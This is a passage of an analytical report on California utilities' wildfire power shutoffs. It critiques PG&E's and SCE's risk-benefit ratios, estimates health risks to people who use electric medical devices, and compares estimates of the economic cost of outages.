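PG&E calculates an ignition probability as part of the catastrophic fire probability that can put a line on its shutoff list. After drawing up the list, it calculates the risk-benefit ratio, but the ignition probability is not among that ratio's listed inputs. The fire side of the ratio apparently starts from a simulated fire, as SCE's does.

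This matters because the harm on the shutoff side is close to certain, while a line left on will probably not start a fire.

At SCE's exchange rates, a day without power on a circuit with 1,000 customers costs $3.6 million (1,440,000 customer-minutes at $2.50 each) plus $250,000 in financial losses, or $3.85 million before the safety term. If a simulated fire would do $50 million of harm and the calculation assumes that the fire starts, the ratio of fire harm to outage harm is about 13, which strongly favors a shutoff. If the line has a 1 percent chance of starting the fire, the expected harm is $500,000 and the ratio is 0.13, which favors leaving the power on. The two harms are equal when the chance of ignition is about 7.7 percent, or 8.3 percent with the $308,000 safety term included.

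The same problem affects the invented circuit from the start of this report, where a fire would destroy 500 homes. SCE's formula gives it a ratio of about 190, but with the 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire assumed there, the expected harm from the fire is about a fifth of the harm from the shutoff.

### What the July ratios imply

Dividing 1 by a published ratio gives the chance of ignition at which a shutoff breaks even under SCE's own values. These are five of the circuits on its list in July 2026:

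| Circuit | Customers | Shutoff harm | Fire harm | Ratio | Break-even chance of ignition | Did SCE cut power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cojo | 12 | $50,000 | $34.5 million | 684 | 0.15% | Yes |
| Concepcion | 251 | $1.1 million | $132.5 million | 125 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Mist | 389 | $1.6 million | $207.7 million | 127 | 0.8% | On part of it |
| Clarinet | 1,779 | $7.5 million | $160.0 million | 21 | 4.7% | No |
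| Painted Cave | 86 | $360,000 | $364.6 million | 1,019 | 0.1% | No |

Cutting off the Cojo circuit's 12 customers was justified if the line had at least a 1 in 684 chance of starting the simulated fire. For Clarinet, the threshold was nearly 1 in 20, mainly because it has many more customers.

It is hard to judge whether the real chances were that high, because a probability that looks tiny for one place and one hour can add up over a whole circuit and a long windstorm. In the earlier illustration, one small cell had a 1 in 5,000 chance of ignition in one hour. If a circuit crosses 20 such cells and the wind lasts six hours, the chance of at least one ignition is about 2.4 percent, treating the 120 cell-hours as independent. That would justify a shutoff on Concepcion or Mist, but not on Clarinet. SCE's July shutoffs may therefore have been right by its own values, though the published ratios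 do not establish this.

Damage found after a shutoff gives a rough check on whether the lines would have been safe with the power on. In May 2026, PG&E's crews found four problems across 31 circuits, so at most 13 percent of the circuits had a visible problem. In July, SCE found no damage on the three circuits where it had cut power. As SCE points out, a branch may strike a line and blow away before the crew arrives, so finding no damage does not prove that the line would have been safe.

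### A test that is hard to fail

SCE counts the same 24-hour outage on both sides of its ratio, once as a result of the fire and once as a result of the shutoff. Even a simulated fire that burned nothing would therefore produce a ratio of about 0.87, because the outage alone would count as $3,600 of harm per customer, compared with about $4,160 for the shutoff.

For the ratio to exceed one, the fire needs to do another $558 of damage per customer on the circuit. With 1,000 customers, that is $558,000, or roughly a third of the value of one building. Cachuma, the largest circuit on the July list, has 2,611 customers, so a fire that destroyed one building would have been enough, and the simulated fire there reached 255 buildings.

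SCE assumes that a fire would cut off the whole circuit for a day, which may be reasonable once a fire has started. But SCE does not weight this outage by the probability of ignition, so it cancels out most of the harm that SCE assigns to the shutoff. Multiplying the entire fire side of the calculation by a realistic chance of ignition would remove most of this effect. PG&E's ratio is not affected because it does not count outages caused by fire.

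Some of SCE's other simplifications make the shutoff look more harmful than it was. The tool counted all 389 customers on Mist, but SCE shut off only part of the circuit, cutting power to 190 customers. The tool also assumed 24-hour outages, while the July outages on the three circuits lasted about 17 to 21 hours. In a windstorm lasting several days, that assumption could instead understate the harm. Neither company lists the health effects of smoke among the harms of a fire, although smoke can affect people far outside the simulated footprint.

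### The Mussey Grade Road Alliance's alternative

Before the utilities adopted their current calculations, the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a community group in San Diego County, argued for including ignition rates. Mitchell's (2021) presentation for the group, *Quantifying Risks and Benefits from Utility Power Shutoff (PSPS)*, proposed sorting fire weather into levels of severity. For each level, analysts would estimate how often such weather occurs, how many fires start, how much more often power lines start them, and how large the losses would be. They would then compare the expected losses with the harm of a shutoff, measured per customer and per hour.

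The power line ignition rate is central to this proposal because it rises steeply with wind speed. Mitchell used outages as a stand-in for ignitions and found that outages increased exponentially with gust speed. A calculation that assumes an ignition at every wind speed cannot reflect this increase. If the calculation included ignition rates, a utility could reserve shutoffs for the most severe weather and rely on stronger equipment in moderate wind.

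Mitchell's model also allows for fires that a shutoff fails to prevent. The benefit of a shutoff is then:

benefit = chance of ignition × share of ignitions prevented × loss from the fire

SCE's and PG&E's ratios in effect set the first two terms to 1. Mitchell listed several fires that power lines had allegedly started before, during or after shutoffs, including the Kincade Fire of October 2019. One possible cause of such fires is that the utility leaves a line on because it does not expect the line to be dangerous.

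Mitchell thought most of the fire-risk inputs to his proposal could be obtained from existing data with moderate effort, but he rated the harm of a shutoff as hard to estimate and left its value per customer per hour to be determined. The possible harms he lists include fires started by generators or outdoor cooking, traffic accidents where signals are out, and deaths when people without phone service learn of a fire too late to escape.

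SCE and PG&E have no separate terms for dangers such as evacuating without phones or traffic lights. The death rates from past shutoffs may reflect some of these dangers, but most of the other blackouts in PG&E's data did not occur in fire weather. A rate taken largely from hurricanes and summer blackouts may not capture the danger to people who lose power in a dry windstorm and have to evacuate.

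Mitchell also commented on a Technosylva analysis of what might have happened if the lines damaged during the 2019 shutoffs had been live. He welcomed the data but thought the analysis overestimated the number of fires by assuming that almost all the damage would start one. It also overstated their number and size by leaving out firefighting and the slow early growth of some fires. But the simulations covered only eight hours, which made the fires too small. Because some of these errors offset others, correcting only one could make the estimate worse.

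### Can screening or longer fires justify the assumption?

The utilities' reports contain two possible answers to this criticism. The first is that the ratio covers only circuits that have already met the fire criteria. Screening raises the average chance of ignition among those circuits, but not to anywhere near 100 percent. It also does little to raise the chance for lines that qualify under PG&E's extreme fire behavior criterion, which does not depend on the chance of ignition. If that chance is low, assuming an ignition greatly exaggerates the expected harm.

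The second answer is that simulations understate the damage from long fires. PG&E says this about its own eight-hour simulation, and the effect could be large. If a fire spread at a constant speed in all directions, its area would grow with the square of the time, so after 24 hours it would cover nine times as much land as after eight. Firefighting, roads and changes in the wind would slow real fires, and the number of buildings lost would depend on where they stood.

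In the 1,000-customer example, a 1 percent chance of ignition would still justify a shutoff if the real fire did at least 7.7 times as much harm as the simulated one. With a chance of 1 in 1,000, the real fire would have to be 77 times as harmful. Understating a fire's harm can therefore offset overstating the chance of ignition on some circuits, but the size of the offset varies by circuit. A utility could account for long fires by simulating more hours, as SCE does, and still include the probability of ignition.

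### When the ratio favors leaving the power on

PG&E's rule that its meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one is older than its current scoring method. PG&E stated the rule, and gave the same reason about short simulations, in its report on the June 2025 shutoff.

There are good reasons to allow an override. A meteorologist may know that a fire would reach a town in its tenth hour, which an eight-hour simulation would miss. But PG&E's written exception covers only errors that make a shutoff look less worthwhile than it is. PG&E describes no corresponding rule for errors that make one look more worthwhile, as when a circuit's ratio is above one only because the calculation assumes an ignition.

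The exception made no difference in May 2026, when every circuit passed. The test gives customers little protection, because almost every circuit passes and PG&E may set the test aside when one fails. PG&E says it shares the results internally at key points in the decision, so they could still prompt a closer look at a circuit with many customers and a ratio only slightly above one, though PG&E does not describe a procedure for that.

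SCE presents its ratio as a way for incident commanders to make sure that the fire risk outweighs the risk of a shutoff. The July results show that the ratio does not determine which circuits lose power. Painted Cave had the highest ratio on the list and kept its power, while Concepcion and Mist lost power with ratios about an eighth as high. SCE bases its decisions largely on live wind readings, and it handles some competing dangers outside the calculation. For example, fire agencies may ask SCE to delay a shutoff because pumps need electricity to supply water for firefighting or because people are still evacuating.

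The ratio also helps the companies meet the CPUC's reporting requirements, and SCE's version is useful for that purpose despite its flaws. Readers who disagree with $2.50 a minute can substitute their own figure and recalculate the result, or multiply the ratio by an estimate of the ignition chance if they have one. PG&E already estimates that chance for each location and hour. If it combined those estimates over a whole circuit and the length of a storm, it could report the expected harm from leaving the power on alongside the harm from cutting it.

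## What does a shutoff do to people who depend on electricity for their health?

A shutoff can stop the machines that some people need to breathe. In California, emergency visits and hospital admissions for lung disease have risen on the days of large shutoffs. No study has yet measured how many deaths the shutoffs have caused, so the utilities' risk calculations use an average rate of deaths per customer-minute without power, based largely on sudden blackouts elsewhere. That average doesn't distinguish short outages from long ones, or people with backup power from people without it.

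### What happens when the battery runs out

An oxygen concentrator takes in room air, removes most of the nitrogen and delivers the remaining oxygen through a tube. Many people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting disease that narrows the airways, use one for much of the day and night. A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. Both devices need electricity. *Co-exposure to planned power outages and wildfire PM2.5 and acute healthcare utilization* (Wilner, Jones-Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports that backup batteries for home medical equipment generally last less than 12 hours, and those for oxygen concentrators often last only three or four hours.

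The danger to a device user therefore rises abruptly when the battery runs out. Treatment continues almost as usual until then, but once it stops, a person who needs constant oxygen or ventilation may be in trouble within minutes. A spare battery or an oxygen cylinder keeps treatment going longer. A prepared user may get through a four-hour outage unharmed, but a 48-hour outage outlasts most home batteries.

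Other needs have different time limits. A home dialysis patient can often postpone a session, but not for many days. Most insulin keeps for weeks at room temperature, so a hot house threatens it more than the loss of refrigeration does. When the battery in a powered wheelchair or hoist runs down, its user may be unable to leave the house or even the bed. A household with its own well loses running water soon after the pump stops. Cordless and internet phones stop working when the household loses power, and cell towers may fail when their backup power runs out, so someone in distress may be unable to call an ambulance.

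Weather can make an outage more dangerous. In June 2012, thunderstorms cut power to about 3.8 million people in the eastern United States, and extreme heat followed. The CDC, the federal public health agency, counted 32 heat-related deaths in four states over the next two weeks. Shutoffs usually come in autumn, but Santa Ana winds can bring heat waves out of season, according to *Beneath the smoke*, an article on the health effects of the 2025 Los Angeles fires. A household without power can't run an air conditioner or an air filter to remove smoke.

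People can also die from carbon monoxide poisoning when they cope with an outage by running a generator or fuel-burning heater in an enclosed space. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* describes carbon monoxide as a major hazard after widespread outages. Carbon monoxide and fires accounted for four of the eight officially reported deaths from the April 28, 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, according to *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026).

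### Deaths in earlier blackouts

Official counts include only deaths that someone traced to the outage. To estimate the rest, researchers compare how many people died with an estimate of how many would have died without the outage.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated how much deaths rose during the New York City blackout of August 14 and 15, 2003. They used death records from 1987 to 2005 and adjusted for weather, season and long-term trends. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent, for a total of about 90 additional deaths. SCE cites this study as a source for the death rate it uses.

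New Yorkers had no warning of the blackout, and they were in a dense city. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, reports that crews in New York carried out 800 elevator rescues. In the canyons and foothills where California's utilities cut power, few people live in tall buildings, but many live far from a hospital. The New York result shows that a blackout can kill many more people than officials notice, but it does not give the death rate for an announced shutoff.

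The Iberian blackout lasted about ten hours, in mild weather. Konstantinoudis and Riou used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to model how many people would have died without the blackout. In Spain, they found 167 more deaths than predicted over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these. Portugal had no clear increase. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated a similar total for Spain, 147, in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. However, their range included zero, and they found the largest increase among people aged 65 to 84.

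Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week in Spain either. Some of the people who died may have been so frail that they would have died within days anyway, or the additional days of ordinary deaths may have hidden a real increase. These explanations imply different amounts of life lost to the blackout, which a simple count of deaths doesn't measure.

For comparison with these studies, SCE's scores imply about one unit on its safety index for every 325,000 customers who lose power for a day. New York had about 8 million residents, so at 2.5 people per customer and 24 hours without power, 90 deaths would be one for every 36,000 customers. The same assumption gives about one death for every 54,000 customers per day in Spain and Portugal together. If one unit on SCE's index is one death, SCE's rate is about a ninth of New York's and a sixth of the rate in Spain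 and Portugal.

SCE may have good reason to use a lower rate, since it also draws on reports from California's 2019 shutoffs, when customers had some warning. But those reports would also give a low rate if the utilities never learned of most deaths. With the New York rate, the safety term would rise from about $308 to $2,800 per customer, and the total modeled harm of a one-day shutoff would rise by about 60 percent. On the Clarinet circuit, the ratio of fire harm to shutoff harm would fall from 21 to about 12. That ratio would still favor a shutoff if a fire were certain, but the chance of ignition needed to justify a shutoff would rise from 4.7 to about 8 percent.

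### Evidence on device users

Prezant, Clair and colleagues examined emergency calls across New York and visits to one hospital, Montefiore Medical Center, in *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare Delivery System*. Calls and visits for breathing and heart problems rose significantly, and the researchers linked the rise to failed respiratory devices. According to *Keeping the power on to home medical devices*, Louisiana hospitals were in effect treating "electricity emergencies" after Hurricane Isaac in 2012, with many patients needing electricity more than medical care.

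However, hospital records can miss the worst outcomes, because deaths can rise without a clear increase in admissions. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* compared Florida nursing homes that lost power after Hurricane Irma in 2017 with those that did not. Residents of homes that lost power had 24 percent higher odds of dying within seven days, but no clear increase in hospitalization overall. Nursing home residents are much frailer than most people on a shutoff circuit, so the size of the effect may not be the same for the wider population.

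The largest study of outages in general is *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations* (McBrien, Mork and colleagues, 2026), which matched 2018 Medicare records for 23 million people aged 65 or over with hourly outage data for 2,161 counties. It compared days when at least 1 percent of a county's customers had been without power for eight hours with other days in the same county and month. Emergency admissions for respiratory disease were 2.5 percent higher on the day of the outage, and those for heart and circulatory disease were 2.0 percent higher the day after. When at least 5 percent of customers lost power, the increases were 6.7 and 3.1 percent.

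Up to 99 percent of people in an affected county may have had power, so the increase was probably much larger among those who lost it. McBrien and colleagues could not separate planned outages from unplanned ones.

The researchers expected a stronger effect in counties where more Medicare patients use electrical equipment at home, but for respiratory admissions they found a weaker one. Device users may be better prepared than other people, or more of them may die before they reach a hospital. The data also group adjustable beds with ventilators. The study therefore doesn't support treating a county's number of device users as a direct measure of its risk, but it also doesn't show that those users are safe.

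### What happened during California's shutoffs

In October 2026, Wilner and colleagues published the first study of hospital and emergency care during the shutoffs themselves. It covers 2013 to 2019, when the median shutoff in their data lasted 86 hours. For each adult who went to an emergency department or had an unplanned hospital admission, they checked whether that person's zip code had a shutoff that day and on the same weekday in the other weeks of that month. Because the study compares each patient only with themselves, lasting differences between patients, such as age, income and smoking, cannot explain the result.

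Wilner and colleagues found that on days when more than 593 customers in a zip code lost power, the odds of a respiratory visit were 6 percent higher. The odds of a visit for COPD were 29 percent higher, with a range of 15 to 44 percent. They found no increase for heart disease or psychiatric conditions. Their results conflict on whether the respiratory increase lasted. The abstract describes the four-day effect as similar, but the detailed results show no increase.

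The absolute increase in any one zip code is small. The study included 516,427 COPD visits in 1,504 zip codes over seven years, or about one per zip code every seven or eight days. A 29 percent increase adds roughly one visit for every 26 days that an average zip code spends in a large shutoff. The effect on the people who lost power was probably greater. If a third of a zip code's residents lost power and the rest were unaffected, a 29 percent increase overall would mean an 87 percent increase among that third.

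The effect was larger when there was wildfire smoke. A moderate amount of smoke, 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air, raised the odds of a respiratory visit by about 1 percent on its own. The same amount of smoke combined with a large shutoff raised the odds by 16 percent, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. People without power cannot filter their air, and some may have gone outside to find electricity.

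Wilner and colleagues' results warrant caution because they adjusted for temperature and smoke but not for wind, and the dry winds that lead to shutoffs can also raise dust that irritates the lungs. They did not count deaths outside hospitals, visits by anyone under 20 or care that people put off. They also could not count the smoke and injuries from fires that the shutoffs prevented, so their study measures only the outage side of the trade-off.

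The study found no increase on days of smaller shutoffs, but that is weak evidence that small shutoffs are safe. With few customers affected, most patients in the zip code still had power, and any harm to the rest would be hard to detect. SCE's July 2026 shutoff affected 453 customers, too few to count as large even if they had all lived in one zip code.

In the best-known death linked to the 2019 shutoffs, a northern California man who depended on oxygen died about 12 minutes after the power went off on October 11. His family said he could not reach his battery-powered supply in time, but the county's autopsy reportedly attributed his death to coronary artery disease. Both accounts could be true, because a loss of oxygen strains a diseased heart, but he might also have died that night even if the power had stayed on.

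One disputed death is weak evidence about the total. If the 2.1 million customers cut off in late 2019 were without power for two days on average, there would have been about 13 deaths at SCE's rate and almost 120 at the New York rate. Either number could have gone unnoticed without a statistical study like those of New York and Spain, because California has more than 700 deaths on an ordinary day.

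### The people missing from Medical Baseline

Medical Baseline is the utilities' main list of people with medical needs for electricity, but it includes some people without a medical device and leaves out some who have one. In May 2026, PG&E planned to shut off lines serving 298 Medical Baseline customers and another 103 who had reported a medical need but weren't enrolled. Those 103 were about a quarter of the medically vulnerable customers PG&E knew of on those lines. PG&E has no count of those who never contacted it.

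Surveys elsewhere suggest that many people who use electric medical equipment are unknown to their utility. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses such equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. In some neighborhoods the share is nearly 17 percent. *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* found that only 40 percent of households with a device user had registered that person with the utility.

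At the New York rate, about 425 of the 5,587 customers SCE warned in July 2026 would have had a device user at home. SCE knew of 129, of whom 109 were on Medical Baseline and 20 had certified a medical need themselves. PG&E's May shutoff cut power to 4,583 customers. At the same rate, about 350 of them would have had a device user at home, compared with 232 on Medical Baseline. These comparisons are rough because some customers are businesses and rural California differs from New York in age and health.

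Another check is the federal emPOWER program, which counts the Medicare patients in each area who use electricity-dependent equipment. McBrien and colleagues estimate that over 3 percent of older adults use such equipment at home. That would be about 180,000 of California's roughly six million residents aged 65 or over. This total leaves out most younger users, including children on ventilators. It also cannot be compared directly with Medical Baseline enrollment, because many people enrolled in that program may have no device. Measuring the gap would require matching the two programs' lists by address.

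A model that counts only enrolled customers will underestimate the harm of a shutoff, and by different amounts in different places. Suppose two circuits each have 40 device users, with 32 enrolled on one and 8 on the other. The model would treat the first as four times as vulnerable and would be more likely to cut power to the second. Multiplying every count by the same correction would not fix this, because the ratio would still be four to one.

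Enrollment probably varies in this way. A tenant whose landlord pays the electric bill may have no account with the utility, and Southern California Edison says it cannot identify which apartment buildings house people with access and functional needs. In New York, neighborhoods with more device users also have more poverty. If poor tenants are less likely to enroll, the model would underestimate harm most in places where fewer people can afford a battery or a hotel.

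The gap also increases the harm, because utilities reserve their most persistent warnings, such as hourly calls and visits from employees, for customers they have listed as vulnerable.

### What warnings, batteries and resource centers achieve

PG&E's May shutoff gives an idea of how many people each form of help reaches:

| Help | Reach |
|---|---|
| Warnings counted as successful, Medical Baseline | 298 of 298 customers |
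| Warnings counted as successful, other known medical needs | 100 of 103 customers |
| Batteries from PG&E's Portable Battery Program | 67 customers on the affected lines |
| Batteries that partner groups delivered during the event | 3 |
| Hotel stays | 10 |
| Resource centers | 1,252 visits |

PG&E's success rate for warnings is high partly because, when an employee visits and nobody answers, PG&E counts leaving a notice on the door as a success. Someone who is in the hospital or cannot get to the door may never see the notice.

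PG&E also told 22 customers that their power was back while it was still off. It corrected most of the messages within minutes, but seven customers waited about two and a half hours for a correction. A device user staying with relatives might have gone home too early. Last-minute changes are a more common problem. In July, SCE added a circuit so late that 313 customers did not get the warning due at least 24 hours ahead, which left them less time to charge batteries or arrange a ride.

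A warning helps only if the person can act on it. PG&E has delivered about 28,000 battery units since July 2020, but only 67 customers had one in May, equal to about a sixth of the 401 customers it knew to have medical needs. Some of the others may have had their own generator or battery, or may not have needed one. PG&E does not report how many had no backup, the number needed to judge whether 67 was enough.

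Resource centers offer a place to charge devices, but SCE's generally close at 10 p.m. On one section of the Mist circuit in July, the power went off at 6:27 p.m. and came back at 11:23 the next morning. An oxygen concentrator with a four-hour battery would have run out at about 10:30 p.m., after the area's center had closed at 10, and a replacement center didn't open until 8 a.m. SCE reported no Medical Baseline customers among those who lost power, and its four centers had three visitors in total. Low attendance could mean that few people needed help, or that those who did could not travel.

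The utilities provide more help than they did in 2019. PG&E reportedly refused many counties access to its Medical Baseline list that year, so local officials could not check on residents. In 2026 it gave county and tribal emergency managers the names of unconfirmed customers twice a day. Its partner groups also offered rides, though nobody requested one in May. The companies report how much help they provide but not whether it prevented illness. A study comparing device users with and without a utility battery during the same shutoff could begin to test this.

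### Two shutoffs with the same customer minutes

An average death rate counts every customer minute without power the same. Suppose circuit A has 12,000 customers who lose power for 4 hours, and circuit B has 1,000 who lose it for 48 hours. Each shutoff totals 2.88 million customer minutes, so the average rate gives the same expected number of deaths for both. At SCE's implied rate, that is about 0.006 deaths per shutoff, or one death in 160 such shutoffs.

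Now suppose 1 percent of customers on each circuit rely on a breathing device. The time they spend without a working device is:

device hours without power = users × (length of outage − battery life)

If the battery outlasts the outage, the result is zero.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Device users | 120 | 10 |
| Device hours without power, no batteries | 480 | 480 |
| With 3-hour batteries | 120 | 450 |
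| With 8-hour batteries | 0 | 400 |

The circuits are equal only if nobody has a battery. With 8-hour batteries, all the danger from device failure is on circuit B, but PG&E's method would still estimate the same number of deaths for both. SCE's method would do worse. Using its fixed 24 hours, it would estimate 12 times as many deaths for circuit A as for circuit B, before any adjustment for vulnerable customers.

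Some harms, however, are most likely just after the power goes off, such as a fall in the dark or a failure to switch to backup oxygen in time. Circuit A has 12 times as many people exposed to that moment. A better estimate would therefore have two parts, one that depends on how many people lose power and another on how long device users go without it.

The population studies do not confirm the steep rise after the battery runs out. McBrien and colleagues looked for a threshold but found none. Admissions instead rose steadily, by about 0.1 percent for each hour without power, which is closer to the pattern implied by an average rate. Wilner and colleagues found no link between the length of a shutoff and hospital visits.

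Neither result rules out a sharp rise in risk for individuals. Batteries run out at different times, so the total for a county would climb gradually even if each user's risk jumped. Nearly all the shutoffs Wilner and colleagues studied lasted more than eight hours, long enough to exhaust many batteries, so they had few shorter shutoffs for comparison. People may also leave home during a long outage. The case for a two-part estimate rests mainly on how the devices work, and nobody yet has the data to determine how to weight the two parts.

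A utility can act before the wind arrives to reduce the time people spend without a working medical device. On circuit B, another 24 hours of battery power for each of the ten device users would cut their combined time without a working device from 400 hours to 160. Restoring power 12 hours sooner instead would cut it to 280. If deaths were estimated from customer minutes alone, the estimate would fall with faster restoration but not with the extra battery power.

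## What does a shutoff cost households and businesses, and who bears it?

Published estimates put the cost of a day without power at roughly $60 to $600 for a household and from about $1,100 to more than $50,000 for a business. Customers who lose power bear almost all of this cost themselves. Cost estimates for the October 2019 shutoffs range from $65 million to more than $3 billion, mostly because some count only households and others count businesses too. PG&E and SDG&E have cut power more often in poorer areas, where dollar losses understate the hardship.

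### How economists price an outage

The simplest method multiplies the electricity that customers did not receive by the value of lost load:

cost = customers × hours × electricity use per hour × value of lost load

Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, priced PG&E's outages with these values:

| Customer | Use per hour (kWh) | Value per kWh | Cost of 24 hours |
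|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 0.8 | $3 | $58 |
| Medical Baseline household | 0.8 | $100 | $1,920 |
| Small business | 1.9 | $25 | $1,140 |
| Medium or large business | 23 | $15 | $8,280 |

Medical Baseline customers accounted for about 5 percent of the outage hours but 29 percent of the cost at these values. The $100 figure is an assumption. Warner and colleagues saw no strong consensus on any of the values, so they also tested figures a third higher and a third lower.

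Such values usually come from surveys, which can ask households what they would pay to avoid an outage or what payment they would accept to put up with one. The second answer is usually higher, partly because income limits what people can pay. Someone who earns $20,000 a year cannot offer $1,000 to keep the power on but might well refuse $1,000 as compensation for losing it. Which question to ask depends on whether customers are entitled to their power or have to pay to avoid a shutoff.

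Business surveys estimate outage costs as lost sales, spoiled stock and extra expenses, minus anything the firm saved or made up later. Wages the firm did not have to pay can count as a saving, so the total may leave out an hourly worker's lost pay.

SDG&E now uses version 2.2 of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, which is based on surveys. In an example that Woldemariam gave the regulator, a minute without power costs a household 8.5 cents and a business $37.64. Over a day, that comes to $122 for the household and about $54,000 for the business, so one business counts as much as 443 households.

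A general equilibrium model represents how prices and production adjust across a region's whole economy after a shock. It can include losses that customer surveys miss, such as those at a factory that has power when its supplier does not.

### Why short outages are a poor guide

The ICE surveys cover outages of up to 24 hours, but the 2019 shutoffs lasted about 53 hours on average, based on customer minutes compiled from utility filings (Vilgalys, 2023, *Equity and Adaptation to Wildfire Risk*).

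Multiplying the cost of a one-day outage by two or three assumes that every hour does the same damage. As a counterexample, Michael Wara, who directs a climate and energy policy program at Stanford University, said in Transport Topics' *Massive California Blackout Could Prevent Fires but at Big Cost* that a five-hour outage may spoil some milk, while a five-day outage spoils everything perishable. Generator fuel also runs out during long outages, because many gas stations can't pump without power. When an outage covers a large area, customers can't turn to shops or offices in the next town. Horing, Sue Wing and Lisk (2023), in *Economic Consequences of Wildfire Adaptation*, therefore consider customer surveys poorly suited to long, widespread outages.

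Estimates can also overstate the cost of a shutoff if they ignore that a warning gives a restaurant time to cancel its deliveries, or that some sales are only postponed. Hurricane losses are also a poor guide because they combine storm damage with the cost of lost power, as the economist Catherine Wolfram pointed out in ExpertFile's *Experts available*.

SDG&E deals with part of this problem by adding $457 per household and $1,371 per business for each shutoff. The household figure is the federal travel allowance for three people's lodging and meals. The business figure is three times that amount, although businesses do not need lodging. SDG&E applies these amounts to every customer, including the many who stay at home.

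### The 2019 estimates

Most of the figures in the press came from Wara. He used the ICE Calculator to estimate that an October shutoff would cost households $65 million, and that including small businesses would raise the total to $2.5 billion, 97 percent of it borne by those businesses, according to News Sniffer's *California power outages could cost region more than $2bn, some experts say*. He left out large businesses because the affected areas were mostly suburban, rural or steep.

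Transport Topics reported Wara's estimate as $2.6 billion for a two-day blackout. Carrier Management (2019) reported more than $3 billion for the first two October shutoffs combined. At the end of the month, KQED gave a range of $65 million to $2.5 billion for another shutoff and attributed it to "experts," although both figures match Wara's earlier calculation.

The price of a minute matters as much as the choice of customers. Vilgalys's figures for 2019 add up to 7.1 billion customer minutes and 2.23 million customer interruptions, counting a customer again for each new shutoff. The same outages cost very different amounts at different prices:

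| Price | Total for 2019 |
|---|---|
| SCE's $250 per customer | $0.6 billion |
| SDG&E's household rate of 8.5 cents a minute, applied to everyone | $0.6 billion |
| Warner and colleagues' values, with their mix of customers | $1.6 billion |
| SCE's $2.50 a minute | $17.8 billion |
| SDG&E's former flat rate of $3.67 a minute | $26.1 billion |

The last two totals are too high to represent lost production alone. California's economy produced roughly $8.5 billion a day in 2019, and the shutoffs affected about one customer in seven for a little over two days. Even if all work in those places had stopped, the lost output would have been under $3 billion. The higher prices make sense only if they also cover much inconvenience and distress.

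Horing and colleagues asked whether the 2019 shutoffs were worth their cost. For each county, they built a general equilibrium model with one representative household and two industries. They combined it with outage records and 35 simulated fires that damaged lines might have started. All 35 together would have destroyed about ten times as much property as that year's actual fires. They considered this unrealistic, so they drew 10,000 random sets of the simulated fires, averaging 4.5 fires each, the usual yearly number of large fires from utility equipment.

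Horing and colleagues found that the shutoffs left the state slightly worse off on average. Nevada County, the worst affected, lost about 1 percent of its economic welfare. But without shutoffs, fire losses at the 95th percentile could have cost some counties up to 5 percent. Whether the shutoffs were worthwhile therefore depends on how much extra one would pay to avoid a rare disaster, and on what the model omits, including deaths and smoke from fires, and illness from outages.

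Nobody kept an official total to check these estimates against. When a reporter asked the governor's emergency office for one, it referred the reporter to other agencies, according to Bisnow's *Why NorCal's Shut-Off, Fire Cost Are So Hard To Quantify*.

### One price for a home and a grocery store

SCE's flat figure of $250 for each customer's financial loss is reasonable as an average, since Warner and colleagues' values give about $330 a day for their mix of customers. But $250 is more than four times their value for a household and less than a quarter of their value for a small business.

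If a grocery store has to throw out $15,000 worth of chilled and frozen food, SCE counts $250 for the loss, plus the $3,600 it assigns to any customer for a day without power. It uses the same amounts for a clinic that cancels its appointments and loses its refrigerated vaccines. Even if the clinic counts as a critical facility, SCE still puts its financial loss at $250.

SDG&E's example prices, with the hotel and meal costs added, give a very different picture of one day:

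| | Household | Business |
|---|---|---|
| SCE, lost minutes and financial loss | $3,850 | $3,850 |
| SDG&E, ICE cost plus lodging and meals | $579 | $55,573 |

SCE's and SDG&E's methods give the same figure for a circuit where about 6 percent of the customers are businesses. SCE's flat price is nearly seven times SDG&E's figure on a purely residential circuit, and about a seventh of it on a circuit where half the customers are businesses. A flat price can therefore be right for a whole service area but badly wrong for the circuit the utility is about to shut off.

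SDG&E itself used a flat price until recently. In October 2025, the regulator's staff objected to its $3.67 per customer minute, noting that actual values ranged from $0.05 for a household to $188 for a large business. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance (2025) then examined 83 sections of line that SDG&E planned to bury, which served 12,074 households and 2,127 businesses. If the average customer minute is worth $3.67 and a household minute is worth $0.05, a business minute must be worth $24.22 on average. Households would then account for about 1 percent of the total value, although they were 85 percent of the customers.

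Using these prices, the Alliance found that burying the lines would pay for itself through fewer shutoffs over 55 years on only five of the 83 sections. Backup batteries, at $20,000 per household and $200,000 per business, would cost less per year than burying on 68 sections, though they too would rarely pay for themselves through avoided outages. Batteries don't stop a live line from starting a fire, so the comparison makes sense only if the utility continues to shut off power. But the Alliance also left out financing costs, which makes burying look cheaper than it is.

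SDG&E's June 2026 filing responded to the regulator's staff but did not name the Alliance. It replaced the flat price with separate values for households and businesses, inside and outside high-risk fire areas. Woldemariam compared three sections of line, each with 110 customers. A one-day outage costs $0.55 million on the section with 10 businesses, $3.0 million on the one with 55, and $4.3 million on the one with 80. Under the old price, the figure would have been $0.58 million for each section. The new method still uses the same value for a corner shop and a factory in the same area.

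### Cheaper ways to prevent ignitions

A shutoff is hard to justify if a cheaper measure would prevent the same fires. PG&E introduced one in 2021. On dangerous days, its fast-trip settings make a line's protective devices more sensitive, so they cut power very quickly when, for example, a branch touches a wire. Customers lose power only if the devices detect a fault.

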